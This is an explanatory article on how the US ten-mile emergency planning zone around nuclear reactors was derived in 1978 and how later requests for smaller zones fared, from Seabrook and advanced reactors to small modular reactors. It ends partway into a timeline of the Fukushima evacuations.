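# Smaller emergency planning zones for small modular reactors

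## How the ten-mile zone was set in 1978

An emergency planning zone is the area around a nuclear reactor in which the operator and local authorities plan in advance how they would warn, shelter or evacuate people. Around US nuclear power plants, it has a radius of about ten miles. That figure comes from a joint task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency. The task force finished its work in November 1978, four months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its report, *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), recommended two zones around every light-water reactor, the ordinary water-cooled kind: one of about ten miles for exposure to the airborne plume, and one of about fifty miles for contaminated food and water.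 Engineers and lawyers usually call the report NUREG-0396, and developers who want a smaller zone still base their arguments on its tests.

In 1976 the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, an association of state radiation officials, asked the NRC to name the most severe accident that off-site agencies should plan for. Under NRC guidance at the time, planners were to prepare for accidents up to the worst design-basis accident, meaning the worst one that a plant's safety systems have to be able to handle. They were to focus mainly on a "low population zone", whose size varied from plant to plant and reached two miles at the second Three Mile Island reactor. But in 1975 the NRC had published the Reactor Safety Study, a probabilistic risk assessment (a model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each). It described core melts with far larger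 releases, and state and local planners could not tell how those accidents should affect their plans.

### A spectrum instead of a single accident

Collins and the rest of the task force gave planners bounds on how far away people might need protection, how soon, and from which radioactive materials, rather than a specific accident to plan for. The accidents they looked at would differ in both the kind and the size of their consequences. A major release might begin anywhere from half an hour to thirty hours after the first failure, and might last from half an hour to several days. A plan written for a huge release that starts the next day would serve people badly in a smaller one that starts in thirty minutes. There was also no obvious way to decide how unlikely an accident had to be before planners could ignore it. A planner could say that serious releases are so unlikely that nobody needs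 to plan at all, or insist on planning for the worst physically possible accident, however improbable.

The task force considered several ways of setting the distance. Basing it on risk, the product of an accident's likelihood and its consequences, would have let planners compare reactors with other hazards, but it required deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the task force thought was outside its job. Collins and colleagues also rejected setting a probability below which an accident would not justify a plan, partly because nobody plans for other emergencies that way. Society had no special plans for some non-nuclear hazards that, by the Reactor Safety Study's figures, were much more probable and could do similar harm. A cost-effectiveness rule would have required pricing the plans and putting a dollar value on injuries averted in an accident that had not happened. The task force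 settled on the consequences of a spectrum of accidents, "tempered by probability considerations", and wrote that planning for radiological emergencies is "a matter of prudence rather than necessity."

The task force also considered basing the emergency planning zone on each plant's low population zone, but rejected the idea for a reason that matters for small reactors. The size of the low population zone depends mostly on the plant's engineered safety features and how they respond to a design-basis accident. In a severe core melt, some or all of those features have failed, so a boundary calculated on the assumption that they work is no guide to where people need protection. The task force therefore wanted one distance for all light-water plants, regardless of design. Thompson (1997), in *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors*, tied the reliance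 on accident consequences to defence in depth, the practice of using several protective layers so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

### Three tests for the distance

Thompson, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, condensed the task force's case for ten miles into three criteria:

- The zone should take in the places where a design-basis accident could produce doses above the protective action guides.
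- It should do the same for the less severe core melts.
- It should be large enough that action inside it would prevent much of the early death and injury from the more severe core melts.

A protective action guide is the projected dose at which authorities advise people to shelter or leave. In 1978 the guides were 1 to 5 rem (the US unit of radiation dose to a person) for the whole body and 5 to 25 rem for the thyroid, which concentrates radioactive iodine. Collins and colleagues stressed that the guides are triggers for action, not acceptable doses. A plan does not fail because some people receive higher doses.

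The task force had plenty of data on design-basis accidents, because every licence application contains a dose calculation for them. It collected the figures for seventy plants with 129 reactor units and examined the loss-of-coolant accident, typically the worst of these accidents. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. The analyst assumes that all of the noble gases and half of the radioactive iodine in the core escape into the containment building, that the building leaks at a fixed rate, that the plume travels in a straight line, and that the weather disperses it less than it would 95 percent of the time.

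Even so, no site exceeded the upper guides beyond ten miles. For more than 70 percent of the plants, the lower guides of 1 and 5 rem did not call for considering action beyond that distance. The whole-body dose at ten miles from the median plant was about a tenth of a rem. Most of the plants that exceeded the lower guides did so because of the thyroid dose, which was typically about 4 rem. Even at this first step, then, the choice of ten miles depended on a judgment about how much margin to require. A planner who wanted every plant to meet the lower guides in bad weather would have chosen a larger zone.

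If the wind does not shift, these doses fall with distance r roughly in proportion to r⁻ᵃ, where a is between 1.5 and 3 depending on the weather. The task force used 1.5 for the conditions in the licensing calculation. With that value, if the dose at one mile is 25 rem, the most that the siting rules allowed at the edge of a plant's exclusion area in the first two hours, it is 8.8 rem at two miles, 2.2 at five and 0.8 at ten. Real curves are less regular. Wadayama, Narukawa and colleagues, who study them for the same purpose, describe a combination of effects, some following a power law and others an exponential one.

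The Reactor Safety Study divided core melts into "melt-through" and "atmospheric" releases. In a melt-through, the molten core melts through the bottom of the containment and releases thousands of curies (a measure of radioactivity). In an atmospheric release, excess pressure or a steam explosion breaks the containment, and hundreds of millions of curies can go straight into the air. Beyond about ten miles, doses from melt-throughs generally stayed below even the lowest protective action guides. Collins and colleagues saw no good reason to treat melt-throughs as less likely than design-basis accidents, because the frequency estimates were too uncertain to show a difference with confidence.

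The task force accepted that an atmospheric release would probably exceed the guide doses at very large distances, beyond a ten-mile zone. For these accidents it used a different standard, the doses that kill or injure people soon after exposure. Early illness begins at around 50 rem to the whole body and significant early injury at around 200 rem.

The ten-mile zone drew on a 1978 study by D. C. Aldrich at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who modelled an atmospheric release under 91 weather sequences, assuming 100 people per square mile. He compared seven responses, from no immediate action to evacuation after a one-hour delay. Most early deaths occurred within about ten miles. Evacuation within an hour reduced early deaths and injuries to roughly zero at every distance. Within five miles, evacuation worked better than sheltering if it began soon enough. Between five and ten miles,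 sheltering in a house with a basement could be about as effective as a fairly prompt evacuation. Beyond ten miles, the choice and speed of response made little difference, and the average number of early deaths was zero under any of the protective strategies.

That is probably the best argument in the document for ten miles. Advance planning mainly makes the response faster, and in Aldrich's results a faster response saves lives only within about ten miles.

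### The dose-distance curves and a lower accident frequency

The task force also plotted the whole range of core melts together, with one curve for each of four whole-body doses (1, 5, 50 and 200 rem). Each curve shows the probability that a person at a given distance would receive more than that dose after a core melt. The dose includes radiation from the passing cloud, material on the ground and material the person breathes in. The task force assumed that the plume again follows a straight line and that nobody takes shelter or leaves.

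For the 1 and 5 rem doses, which mark the protective action guides, Collins and colleagues gave one percentage for both doses at each distance: about 70 percent at two miles, 40 percent at five and 30 percent at ten. They gave no numbers in their text for the 50 and 200 rem curves, writing only that the probability of large doses drops substantially at about ten miles. Thompson described the 200 rem curve in the same terms.

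The probability of reaching the guide dose falls by thirty percentage points between two and five miles, but by only ten between five and ten miles. At ten miles, a person in the path of the plume from a core melt still has nearly a one-in-three chance of receiving a dose that calls for action. These figures alone don't justify stopping at ten miles. The case for that limit must rest on the steeper drop in life-threatening doses with distance and on the short distance that releases from melt-throughs travel.

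The radius of the food zone depended heavily on the dose threshold used to set it. If a core melted, the chance that an infant drinking local milk would exceed the 10 rem thyroid guide was about 80 percent at ten miles and 40 percent at twenty-five. The task force would have recommended a zone of about twenty-five miles under that guide. It recommended fifty because it expected other federal agencies to call for measures, such as putting cows on stored feed, at doses as low as 1.5 rem.

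All of these are conditional probabilities, and they leave out how often core melts happen. The quantity that puts this back is the exceedance frequency, the expected number of times per reactor-year that the dose at distance r exceeds a level D:

F(D, r) = Σᵢ fᵢ × Pᵢ(D, r)

Here fᵢ is the frequency of accident sequence i, and Pᵢ(D, r) is the probability that the dose at r exceeds D if that sequence occurs. Dividing by the total frequency of core melts gives back the conditional curve:

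C(D, r) = F(D, r) / Σᵢ fᵢ

Collins and colleagues used a simplified calculation, multiplying the total frequency of core melts by the probability that a melt would require someone outside the zones to act on a guide dose. The Reactor Safety Study put the frequency at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000. The probability was 30 percent, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or about one in 67,000 (their text has one in 50,000). They expected US plants to accumulate 500 reactor-years within a few years, and over that period the chance that anyone outside the zones would have to act was about one in a hundred.

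Now suppose that a new design makes every core-melt sequence a thousand times rarer and changes nothing else.

| Distance | Chance of exceeding the guide doses, given a core melt | Exceedances per reactor-year, 1978 estimate | Exceedances per reactor-year, core melts 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 70% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 miles | 40% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 miles | 30% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

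Every exceedance frequency falls a thousandfold. The conditional probabilities do not change, because the factor of a thousand appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for C and cancels. People ten miles away would therefore have to act far less often with the new reactor, but if its core did melt, the danger would reach just as far as before.

The cancellation holds only if every type of core melt becomes rarer by the same factor. In an invented example, one core melt in five (1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year) ends in an atmospheric release that always exceeds the guide dose at ten miles, and the other four (4 × 10⁻⁵) are melt-throughs that exceed it one time in eight. The total frequency of exceeding the dose at ten miles is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the conditional probability is 30 percent, as in the table. If a designer makes only the melt-throughs a thousand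 times rarer, the total frequency drops to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the reactor is safer. But almost every remaining core melt causes an atmospheric release, so the conditional probability rises above 99 percent. If the designer instead makes only the atmospheric releases a thousand times rarer, the total frequency drops to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the conditional probability to about 12.5 percent. One can therefore infer very little about the shape of the curve from a low core damage frequency (the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel).

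A smaller release, by contrast, changes the Pᵢ. By the 1.5-power rule, a release that gives 25 rem at one mile gives 1 rem at about 8.5 miles. If the release is a tenth as large, the 1 rem point moves in to about 1.8 miles. If the accident is instead a tenth or even a thousandth as likely, the point does not move. Developers of small reactors tend to offer smaller releases and less likely accidents together, but the two have quite different effects under the 1978 tests.

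### How much weight probability carried

Probability influenced the ten-mile figure, mostly indirectly. A conditional curve for all core melts weights each kind of release by its frequency relative to the others, so a catastrophic but comparatively rare sequence has little effect on it. The task force also considered likelihood as well as size when it thought it inappropriate to write specific plans for the most severe and most improbable core melts.

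Collins and colleagues did not use the low absolute frequency of core melts to shrink the zone, although they had the numbers to do so. They estimated that severe reactor accidents were at least a hundred times less likely than the hurricanes and severe tornadoes for which states needed an emergency response. They also pointed out that areas inside the hundred-year flood plain had no explicit requirement to plan for emergencies, but they still recommended planning around reactors.

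Some of this was caution about the estimates. Collins and colleagues repeatedly noted that the core-melt frequency was highly uncertain. The Reactor Safety Study had analysed only two reactors, and reviewers were disputing parts of it. Collins and colleagues called it the best source available and said that calculations based on it confirmed their judgment that planning out to a common distance was prudent.

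The word "tempered" still leaves room for argument because the task force never stated a screening frequency, a cut-off below which an accident sequence is left out of the calculation. Supporters of a smaller zone can fairly point out that the task force used likelihood to limit the scope of planning and refused to plan in detail for the very worst case. Opponents can fairly respond that it considered basing planning on a probability cut-off and rejected the idea. The opponents' reading seems closer to the text, but the task force left the cut-off open, so NuScale, a developer of small reactors, later had to propose one.

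### A base for a larger response

The ten-mile limit was easier to defend because Collins and colleagues expected planning inside the zone to help people outside it. They thought authorities could act ad hoc beyond ten miles, using the same considerations as for the first decisions. For the largest releases, they wanted planners to judge whether plans written mainly for smaller accidents could be expanded, with federal agencies helping to house and feed evacuees and deal with contaminated land and water. Thompson summarizes their reasoning as being that detailed planning within the zone would provide "a substantial base" for expanding the response.

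The claim is plausible. The task force asked for a list of responsible organisations and ways to activate them, communication networks, actions chosen in advance, procedures and training for emergency workers, radiation instruments, operations centres and assembly points, and tests of the plans. It did not want fallout shelters, stocks of decontamination gear or exercises involving the public. Apart from the assembly points, nearly everything it asked for would also be useful beyond ten miles, and a county that already knows which organisations to call can also call others farther away. People farther from the plant also have more time, since the task force estimated that a plume takes half an hour to two hours to travel five miles and one to four hours to travel ten.

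Collins and colleagues offered little evidence, though, and no case in which a plan for a small area had been expanded to cover a large one. Their closest examples were large chemical releases and dam failures in which authorities had reduced the harm without special planning, which supports improvisation as much as planning. They wrote only that "some additional reduction" in exposures from planning seemed reasonable, and that it would be hard to take into account in siting reviews. A real case came in 2011, when authorities evacuated people from beyond the planned distance after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

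The reasoning in the 1978 report also starts from a ten-mile zone. It does not address expanding a response from a zone that ends at the plant fence, where there would be no off-site plan to expand. Someone who proposes such a zone can argue that general emergency services would be enough, and the chemical and dam cases lend that some support, but that is a different claim from the report's.

### Adoption after Three Mile Island

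The NRC published the report for comment on 15 December 1978. On 28 March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, and the NRC kept the comment period open until May so that people could take the accident into account. In October 1979 the commissioners endorsed both zones in a policy statement, *Planning Basis for Emergency Responses to Nuclear Power Reactor Accidents*. They repeated that the distances were large enough to provide a base for activity outside the zones, "should this ever be needed."

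Congress and its auditors also pressed for binding rules. The Comptroller General had recommended that the NRC license no new plant until federal reviewers had concurred in its off-site plans. The NRC included both this recommendation and the zones in its proposed regulations.

The final rule appeared on 19 August 1980 (Cutchin 1980). To get or keep an operating licence, a company had to submit state and local emergency plans as well as its own. The NRC then had to find "reasonable assurance" that people outside the plant could and would be protected, relying on the Federal Emergency Management Agency for the off-site part. From April 1981, a plant that failed this standard had four months to correct the deficiencies before the NRC decided whether to shut it down. State and local authorities had to be able to alert the public within about fifteen minutes of hearing from the operator.

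The commissioners gave the accident at Three Mile Island as their reason. It had convinced them that good siting and engineering "must be bolstered" by the ability to protect people during an accident. They had also learned from it that events inside a plant affect how local authorities react even when little radiation escapes. In less than two years, off-site planning had gone from a matter of prudence to what the NRC called an essential part of protecting the public, though the distance and the technical case for it had not changed.

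The NRC received more than 200 letters on the proposal. Some commenters wanted ten miles set as a maximum, and some wanted the NRC to delete its references to the 1978 report so that lawyers would not fight over its meaning in licensing hearings. Others doubted that the NRC had any authority beyond the plant's own land, or complained that a state or county could now veto a reactor by refusing to plan. The NRC replied that states already had comparable powers through zoning, land-use law and utility regulation. It conceded that those powers mostly bear on a single siting decision, whereas emergency planning requires the state and county to renew their commitment periodically. The NRC later denied a petition from a citizens' group in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to widen the zone to twenty miles.

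### The exceptions for small reactors

The 1980 regulations set lighter requirements for research and test reactors and left the size of their zones to case-by-case decisions instead of fixing it at ten miles. According to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2020), the commission's 1983 guidance for facilities of up to 50 megawatts of thermal power allowed the zone to end anywhere from the operations boundary, which can be the reactor building itself, to 800 metres beyond it. For facilities above 50 megawatts, reviewers would decide the size case by case.

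The NRC may also set a different zone, case by case, for gas-cooled power reactors and for power reactors of less than 250 megawatts thermal. Shaver (2021), in *NuScale Power, LLC Response to NRC Request for Additional Information*, cited the provision for small reactors to support NuScale's own sizing method, which takes its focus on dose and consequences from the 1978 report.

The NRC justified its lighter treatment of research reactors by their lower radiological hazard, and the 250-megawatt limit for small power reactors fits the same reasoning. Thermal power is a rough measure of how much radioactive material a core contains, so a 250-megawatt reactor holds about a twelfth as much as a 3,000-megawatt one. If the same fraction escaped from each, the 1.5-power rule would put any given dose about five times closer to the small reactor. Neither exception depends on how likely an accident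 is. The NRC set no specific test for the power-reactor exception, so an applicant below 250 megawatts knew that the agency would consider a smaller zone but had to work out for itself what it would need to show.

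## Seabrook and the advanced reactors of the 1990s: early requests for smaller zones

Owners of large reactors were asking for smaller zones within about five years of the 1980 rule. In 1985 the operator of Calvert Cliffs in Maryland asked the NRC to cut its zone from ten miles to two, and in 1986 the owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire asked for one mile. According to Thompson, who reviewed the requests in 1997, each request relied on a study of that particular plant, which had found less risk than the task force assumed in 1978. The NRC staff told the Calvert Cliffs operator in April 1988 that they could not consider its request while the agency was still studying severe accidents, but the Seabrook request got much further.

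### The one-mile request

Seabrook is near the coast, 40 miles north of Boston. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up* put the population within ten miles at 140,000, with as many as 70,000 people on the nearby beaches in summer. The zone included seventeen communities in New Hampshire and six in Massachusetts, and the plant needed approved off-site plans for all of them. In September 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to submit plans for the six in his state. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) quoted him as warning of radiation dangers "against which emergency planning and evacuation cannot adequately protect."

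With a one-mile zone, the owners would not have needed Dukakis's cooperation. Archivists at Digital Commonwealth, summarising a broadcast from the time, say the request would have cut Massachusetts out of the discussion. But the owners had started the technical work before Dukakis refused. Their consultants, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, completed a full probabilistic risk assessment of the plant in 1983, then two studies of emergency planning in December 1985 and April 1986. The lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, sent the April study to the NRC in July 1986.

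Thomas Novak, whose division coordinated the NRC's review, described that study in a memo of 12 August 1986. The agency filed it with an unrelated memo about valves, Denton's *Deficient Operator Actions Following Dual Function Valve Failures* (1986). The consultants had concluded that evacuating people within one mile of Seabrook would protect the public at least as well as evacuating people within ten miles of the plants in the Reactor Safety Study. They made three comparisons:

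- They compared the risk of early death for people within a mile, if nobody took immediate protective action, with the NRC's proposed safety goal.
- They compared early deaths at Seabrook after a one-mile evacuation with the Reactor Safety Study's results, which assumed evacuation out to 25 miles.
- They compared the risk of receiving 1, 5, 50 and 200 rem at various distances from Seabrook with the task force's 1978 results for ten miles, again with no immediate protective action.

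The dose comparison uses the risk that the task force left at ten miles as a benchmark. People eleven miles from an older plant had no evacuation plan. If people two miles from Seabrook were no more likely than they were to receive a given dose, the owners could reasonably ask why people at two miles needed a plan.

This result came from a reduction in the share of core melts that worry emergency planners most, those in which the containment fails early or the release bypasses it. According to Novak's memo to Denton, that share was more than 300 times smaller at Seabrook than in the Reactor Safety Study, mainly because the consultants gave credit for the strength of the containment. They put the core-melt frequency itself somewhat above the Reactor Safety Study's figure, because they had assessed more fully how one failure can lead to another. They took their source terms (the amount, kind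 and timing of radioactive material released) largely from the Reactor Safety Study, and took no credit in the April study for newer research that pointed to smaller releases.

Under the 1978 tests this is a better argument than a low core damage frequency, because it changes what happens after a core melt. But it relies entirely on the containment. Suppose that one core melt in five used to lead to a large release, as in the previous section's invented example, and that the improved share is 300 times smaller, or one in 1,500. If one core melt in a hundred bypassed the containment, which stronger concrete would not prevent, large releases would be about sixteen times as common as that figure suggests.

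### What Brookhaven would and would not confirm

Novak's staff wanted the review to concentrate on how the containment would behave and how a release might bypass it. They turned to Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which had already examined the containment failure modes and source terms in *A Review of the Seabrook Station Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Khatib-Rahbar, Agrawal and colleagues, 1985). Brookhaven proposed to build its own structural model of the containment, with special attention to how the concrete behaves after it cracks. It also proposed to check the accident probabilities and dose calculations, and planned to finish by the end of October 1986.

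Themis Speis, another NRC manager, thought the agency should first decide whether it could grant such a request. He drew up a decision chart, which included the questions of whether Seabrook differed significantly from other pressurised-water reactors with large dry containments and whether it had an "immediate need" that could not wait for a change in the general rule. For a plant with neither, the chart ended in the words "give up!" Speis was right to ask, since an argument from containment strength might apply to many plants, and the NRC would then have been rewriting its rule through an exemption. Novak considered the chart's conditions essentially met and went ahead with the technical review.

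Brookhaven issued a draft on 5 December 1986. Its reviewers had also examined accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down and further routes around the containment, which the owners' April study had not covered. They wrote that they could not validate any of the risk profiles or accident probabilities. In Benaraya (1987), *Comments Pertinent to BNL Report "Technical Evaluation of the EPZ Sensitivity Study"*, NRC staff found this far too cautious. They argued that Brookhaven had worked with the Seabrook risk reports for several years and should be able to judge whether a core melt was likely to rupture or bypass the containment. They asked whether even a fivefold change in the core-melt frequency would affect the conclusions. They also complained that Brookhaven had built pessimistic assumptions into its graphs, so that readers would mistake upper bounds for likely values.

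The sharpest disagreement concerned the steam generators. Thin metal tubes there separate the reactor's own water from the steam system, which runs outside the containment. If a core melts while the reactor is still at high pressure, the tubes may burst and let radioactive material out. Brookhaven used a range of 0.01 to 0.3 for the likelihood of this. Benaraya's staff thought the most likely value was close to zero, and they objected to treating the range as a probability. They argued that the tubes either hold or don't under those conditions, so the range reflected how likely the experts were to be wrong about the physics. If the experts were wrong, the tubes might burst in every high-pressure core melt.

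That seems right as a point about probability, but it does little to support a one-mile zone. An error of this kind would remove most of the benefit of a strong containment in a whole class of accidents, not just in one accident in a hundred. Emergency planning outside the plant partly protects against such errors.

Benaraya's staff did not always side with the owners. Radioactive material can also bypass the containment if valves fail and high-pressure coolant bursts into weaker pipes outside. The consultants had estimated how often a single valve would fail using data from valves installed in pairs, which the staff thought looked "highly optimistic." The staff also praised the draft's preface for making clear that Brookhaven had evaluated selected issues and had not validated the plant's total risk. In the early 1990s, NRC staff reviewed Seabrook's accident analysis under a separate programme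 and likewise noted that such reviews were not intended to validate the bottom-line numbers.

### The licensing board's ruling

Public Service Company of New Hampshire petitioned for an exemption and a waiver on 18 December 1986. Six days later, NRC chairman Lando Zech explained the procedure in a letter to a New Hampshire congressman. To get a waiver, the company had to show that applying the ten-mile rule in Seabrook's circumstances would not serve the purpose for which the NRC adopted it. A licensing board would first decide whether the company had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough on its face to go forward. The commissioners would consider the petition only if the board found that it had.

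The rule's purpose made this test hard to meet. In a 1983 decision on the San Onofre plant in California, the NRC commissioners had explained that the rule was based on the assumption that "despite application of stringent safety measures, a serious nuclear accident may occur." Showing only that such an accident is very unlikely does not really contradict that assumption. Seabrook's owners probably had to show that emergency planning beyond a mile would achieve little even if the core melted, which is why the containment mattered so much.

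On 22 April 1987 the board ruled that the owners had not made a prima facie case. In the passage Thompson quotes, it found several areas where they had not presented complete results "sufficient to inspire confidence that their motion deserves further consideration at this time." In June, Robert Bores of the NRC told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that the board had deliberately left open the possibility of granting the petition if convincing information arrived later. So the board rejected the motion because the evidence was insufficient, and did not hold that a strong containment could never justify a smaller zone.

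Bores's letter also describes the emergency plans for the beaches, the nearest of which was almost two miles from the reactor. Analysts had estimated evacuation times under 95 sets of conditions, and for the summer beach crowds these ran from about two and a half hours to four hours and twenty minutes. The New Hampshire plans allowed officials to consider closing the beaches early, before the plant's condition would ordinarily call for any action outside it. They also provided sirens that could carry voice messages, and transport for people without cars. Bores thought the plans could protect the beach crowds. With a one-mile zone, the rule would not have required any of these preparations at the beaches.

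### A licence with the ten-mile zone

The NRC found another way around Massachusetts' refusal to cooperate. In late October 1987, as Education Week (1987) reported, the commissioners voted unanimously to let licensing boards consider evacuation plans written by the utilities at Seabrook and at Shoreham on Long Island, where New York was also refusing to cooperate. Zech justified the change by what the commission called its "realism doctrine", the belief that state and local governments would act to protect people in a real emergency whatever they had said beforehand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Eases Curbs on A-Plant Licenses*, opponents led by Dukakis and Governor Mario Cuomo of New York replied that nobody could safely evacuate the areas around the two plants. Teachers near Seabrook had said they would not take part in an evacuation.

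In November the commissioners voted 4–1 to allow consideration of the utility's plan for the six Massachusetts towns (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Lifts Key License Delay for A-Plant*). A full exercise followed in June 1988, and in December FEMA tentatively approved both the utility's plan and New Hampshire's (Los Angeles Times, *Seabrook Evacuation Plans Tentatively Approved*). The NRC's *Issuance of Facility Operating License NPF-67* (1989) allowed the owners to test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power from 26 May 1989. The licensing board authorised a full-power licence on 9 November, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's appeal (1990).

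The NRC's appeal board sent some emergency-planning questions back to the licensing board, but the commissioners let the plant start because they judged the questions not significant for Seabrook. The reactor was in commercial operation by October 1990. In January 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the full-power licence but sent one issue back to the NRC for better reasoning. Seabrook still has a ten-mile zone, and NextEra Energy Resources' *Seabrook Station* lists the same number of communities, seventeen in New Hampshire and six in Massachusetts.

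The commissioners had therefore kept the ten-mile distance and allowed the company to stand in for the state. This was weaker preparation than the 1980 rule was meant to produce, since it relied on officials to carry out a plan they had rejected, but it still provided sirens, assigned duties and an exercise out to ten miles. The NRC had kept these measures despite low estimates of accident risk. In 1990 the NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, answered questions about Seabrook and put the chance of severe fuel damage at perhaps one in ten thousand per reactor-year. In most such accidents, he expected other safety systems to prevent lethal doses outside the plant for the first eight hours. He still expected protective actions to significantly reduce exposure nearby.

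### Advanced reactors with rarer core melts

By then reactor manufacturers were designing a new generation of large light-water plants. "Evolutionary" designs, such as General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, improved on existing plants. "Passive" designs, such as Westinghouse's AP600, relied more on gravity and natural circulation than on pumps. Both had lower calculated accident probabilities than operating reactors, and the industry thought their off-site planning should be simpler.

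In April 1993 the NRC staff raised the question in a paper to the commissioners (SECY-93-092), which dealt mainly with less conventional designs. The commissioners replied in July that it was "premature to reach a conclusion", but told the staff to stay open to simpler requirements for reactors with greater safety margins and to propose technical criteria. By February 1995 the staff had narrowed the work to evolutionary and passive light-water reactors, because nobody was seeking certification of the other designs and they had too little risk data on them. This work led to Thompson's paper of January 1997 (SECY-97-020).

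The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed that the dose half a mile from a new reactor should stay below 1 rem for about the first 24 hours after an accident in which the containment held. It also proposed that accident sequences exceeding this limit at the site boundary should have a combined frequency below one in a million per reactor-year. The comparison is rough because the doses are measured slightly differently, but someone living at the new plant's fence would be in danger less than a tenth as often as the 1978 figures implied for people just outside the ten-mile zone, who had no detailed plan. This is a serious argument for a smaller zone if planning should depend on how often people will need it.

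However, the NRC staff made a fair complaint that the institute had described a level of safety at which little or no off-site planning would be necessary, but had not explained how to use it to set the size of a zone. The proposal also didn't explain which accidents planners should prepare for.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, presented a more complete scheme at the meeting summarised in the NRC's *Public Meeting on January 24, 1995, Regarding the Reassessment of Emergency Planning* (1995). It wanted to replace the zone with a "response area" close to the plant, where people would get prompt warning, and an "awareness area" beyond it, where any effects would be small and slow. The response area would end where people would not receive 1 rem for about a day or longer after a "maximum credible accident". This boundary depends heavily on an unstated judgment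 about how probable an accident must be to count as "credible". The scheme also returns to planning around a single accident, which the 1978 task force had avoided.

### The staff's answer in 1997

Thompson and his staff ran the new designs through the three 1978 tests, and Brookhaven again did the core-melt calculations. For design-basis accidents, doses fell below the protective action guides within about two miles, so on that test alone the zone could have been smaller. Core melts were rarer in the new designs, but their consequences were not much smaller than in the earlier results. The chance of exceeding 1 rem in the less severe melts still dropped substantially at about ten miles, as did the chance of exceeding 200 rem in the more severe ones.

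The staff also compared warning times. In the new designs, a release could begin about an hour and a half after operators recognised a severe accident, compared with half an hour in the 1978 report. The staff did not think the extra hour justified dropping the requirement for prompt warning. The mixture of radioactive materials was essentially the same. Thompson concluded that "rigid application" of the criteria gave no reason to change the planning requirements.

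He did not rule out changing the criteria. If planners left out some sequences because they were so improbable, or because a design had features to prevent them, the zone might shrink. But the staff wanted three issues addressed first:

- the probability, "if any", below which planners could ignore an accident;
- whether more safety in one layer of defence in depth could justify less in another;
- whether the federal, state and local agencies responsible for emergencies would accept the change.

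The words "if any" left open whether there should be a cut-off at all, as the task force had in 1978. Even an agreed cut-off would be hard to apply. NRC research on five plants had updated the Reactor Safety Study and generally found equal or lower risk, but the results were highly uncertain. The answer would also depend on how analysts group accidents. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, an accident type with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is included, but if the analyst divides it into four variants of 5 × 10⁻⁷ each, all four are excluded.

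On defence in depth, Thompson pointed to the commission's 1986 policy on safety goals, which treats emergency response as additional protection alongside accident prevention and mitigation. A designer can reasonably argue that emergency planning can be reduced as reactors improve. But the estimate used to justify the reduction comes from an analysis of prevention and mitigation, and emergency planning exists partly in case that analysis is wrong. The Seabrook tubes are a good example. The staff did not say whether relying more on prevention and mitigation and less on emergency planning was acceptable, only that someone would have to justify it.

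Reactor designers cannot meet the demand for acceptance by other agencies through calculation alone. Thompson did not connect this demand with Massachusetts, but he reviewed the Seabrook request in the same paper, and that case clearly showed why acceptance matters. State and local officials run the evacuations and would have to improvise if a release went beyond a smaller zone.

None of the three issues was settled in 1997. The NRC staff said that resolving them would take significant resources and that the industry had not petitioned for a change, so the staff would wait for a petition. The Nuclear Energy Institute had told the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November 1996 that the industry might submit one.

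The two requests failed for almost opposite reasons. Seabrook's owners calculated a much smaller chance of a large release once the core has melted, which counts under the 1978 tests, but they could not convince the board that their results were complete. More analysis might have rescued their case. For the advanced reactors, the staff accepted that the calculated accident probabilities were lower but found that this made little difference under the existing tests. Refining the core damage frequency further would not have helped, because the NRC first had to decide whether the rarity of accidents should count.

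Both requests also used ten miles as a benchmark, but that distance was less precise than the requests required. The commissioners had acknowledged in a 1987 decision on Shoreham that the safety margins of the ten-mile radius "were not calculated in any precise fashion." A distance chosen by judgment is difficult to challenge with a calculation, whether the aim is to enlarge it or reduce it. The commissioners later cited the Shoreham decision when they turned down three petitions that sought, among other things, larger zones or zones sized site by site.

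Thompson did allow one argument for change that avoided the dispute over rare accidents. He thought the same evaluation process would be appropriate for more advanced designs, such as the modular gas-cooled reactor, and that changes might be warranted if potential accidents had smaller consequences or if releases differed in timing or composition.

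## Fukushima: evacuating beyond the planned distance

The 1978 task force had assumed that authorities could extend a response beyond the planned zone. The Japanese government had to try this in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactor cores melted.

Japan's planning zone reached 8 to 10 kilometres (5 to 6 miles) from a plant. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had written in 2007 that nobody farther away would need to shelter or evacuate. The Commission based the distance on hypothetical releases that it thought could not occur. The Council, which is part of the US National Academies and separate from the NRC, noted that Japanese officials had not taken planning for a severe accident seriously because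 they considered such an accident implausible. Because the plan inside the zone was also weak, Fukushima does not cleanly compare people who had a good plan with people who had none.

### From two kilometres to thirty

| Date and time (2011) | Area | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Within 2 km | Evacuate (prefectural order) |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Within 3 km | Evacuate; shelter indoors from 3 to 10 km |
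| 12 March, 05:44 | Within 10 km | Evacuate |
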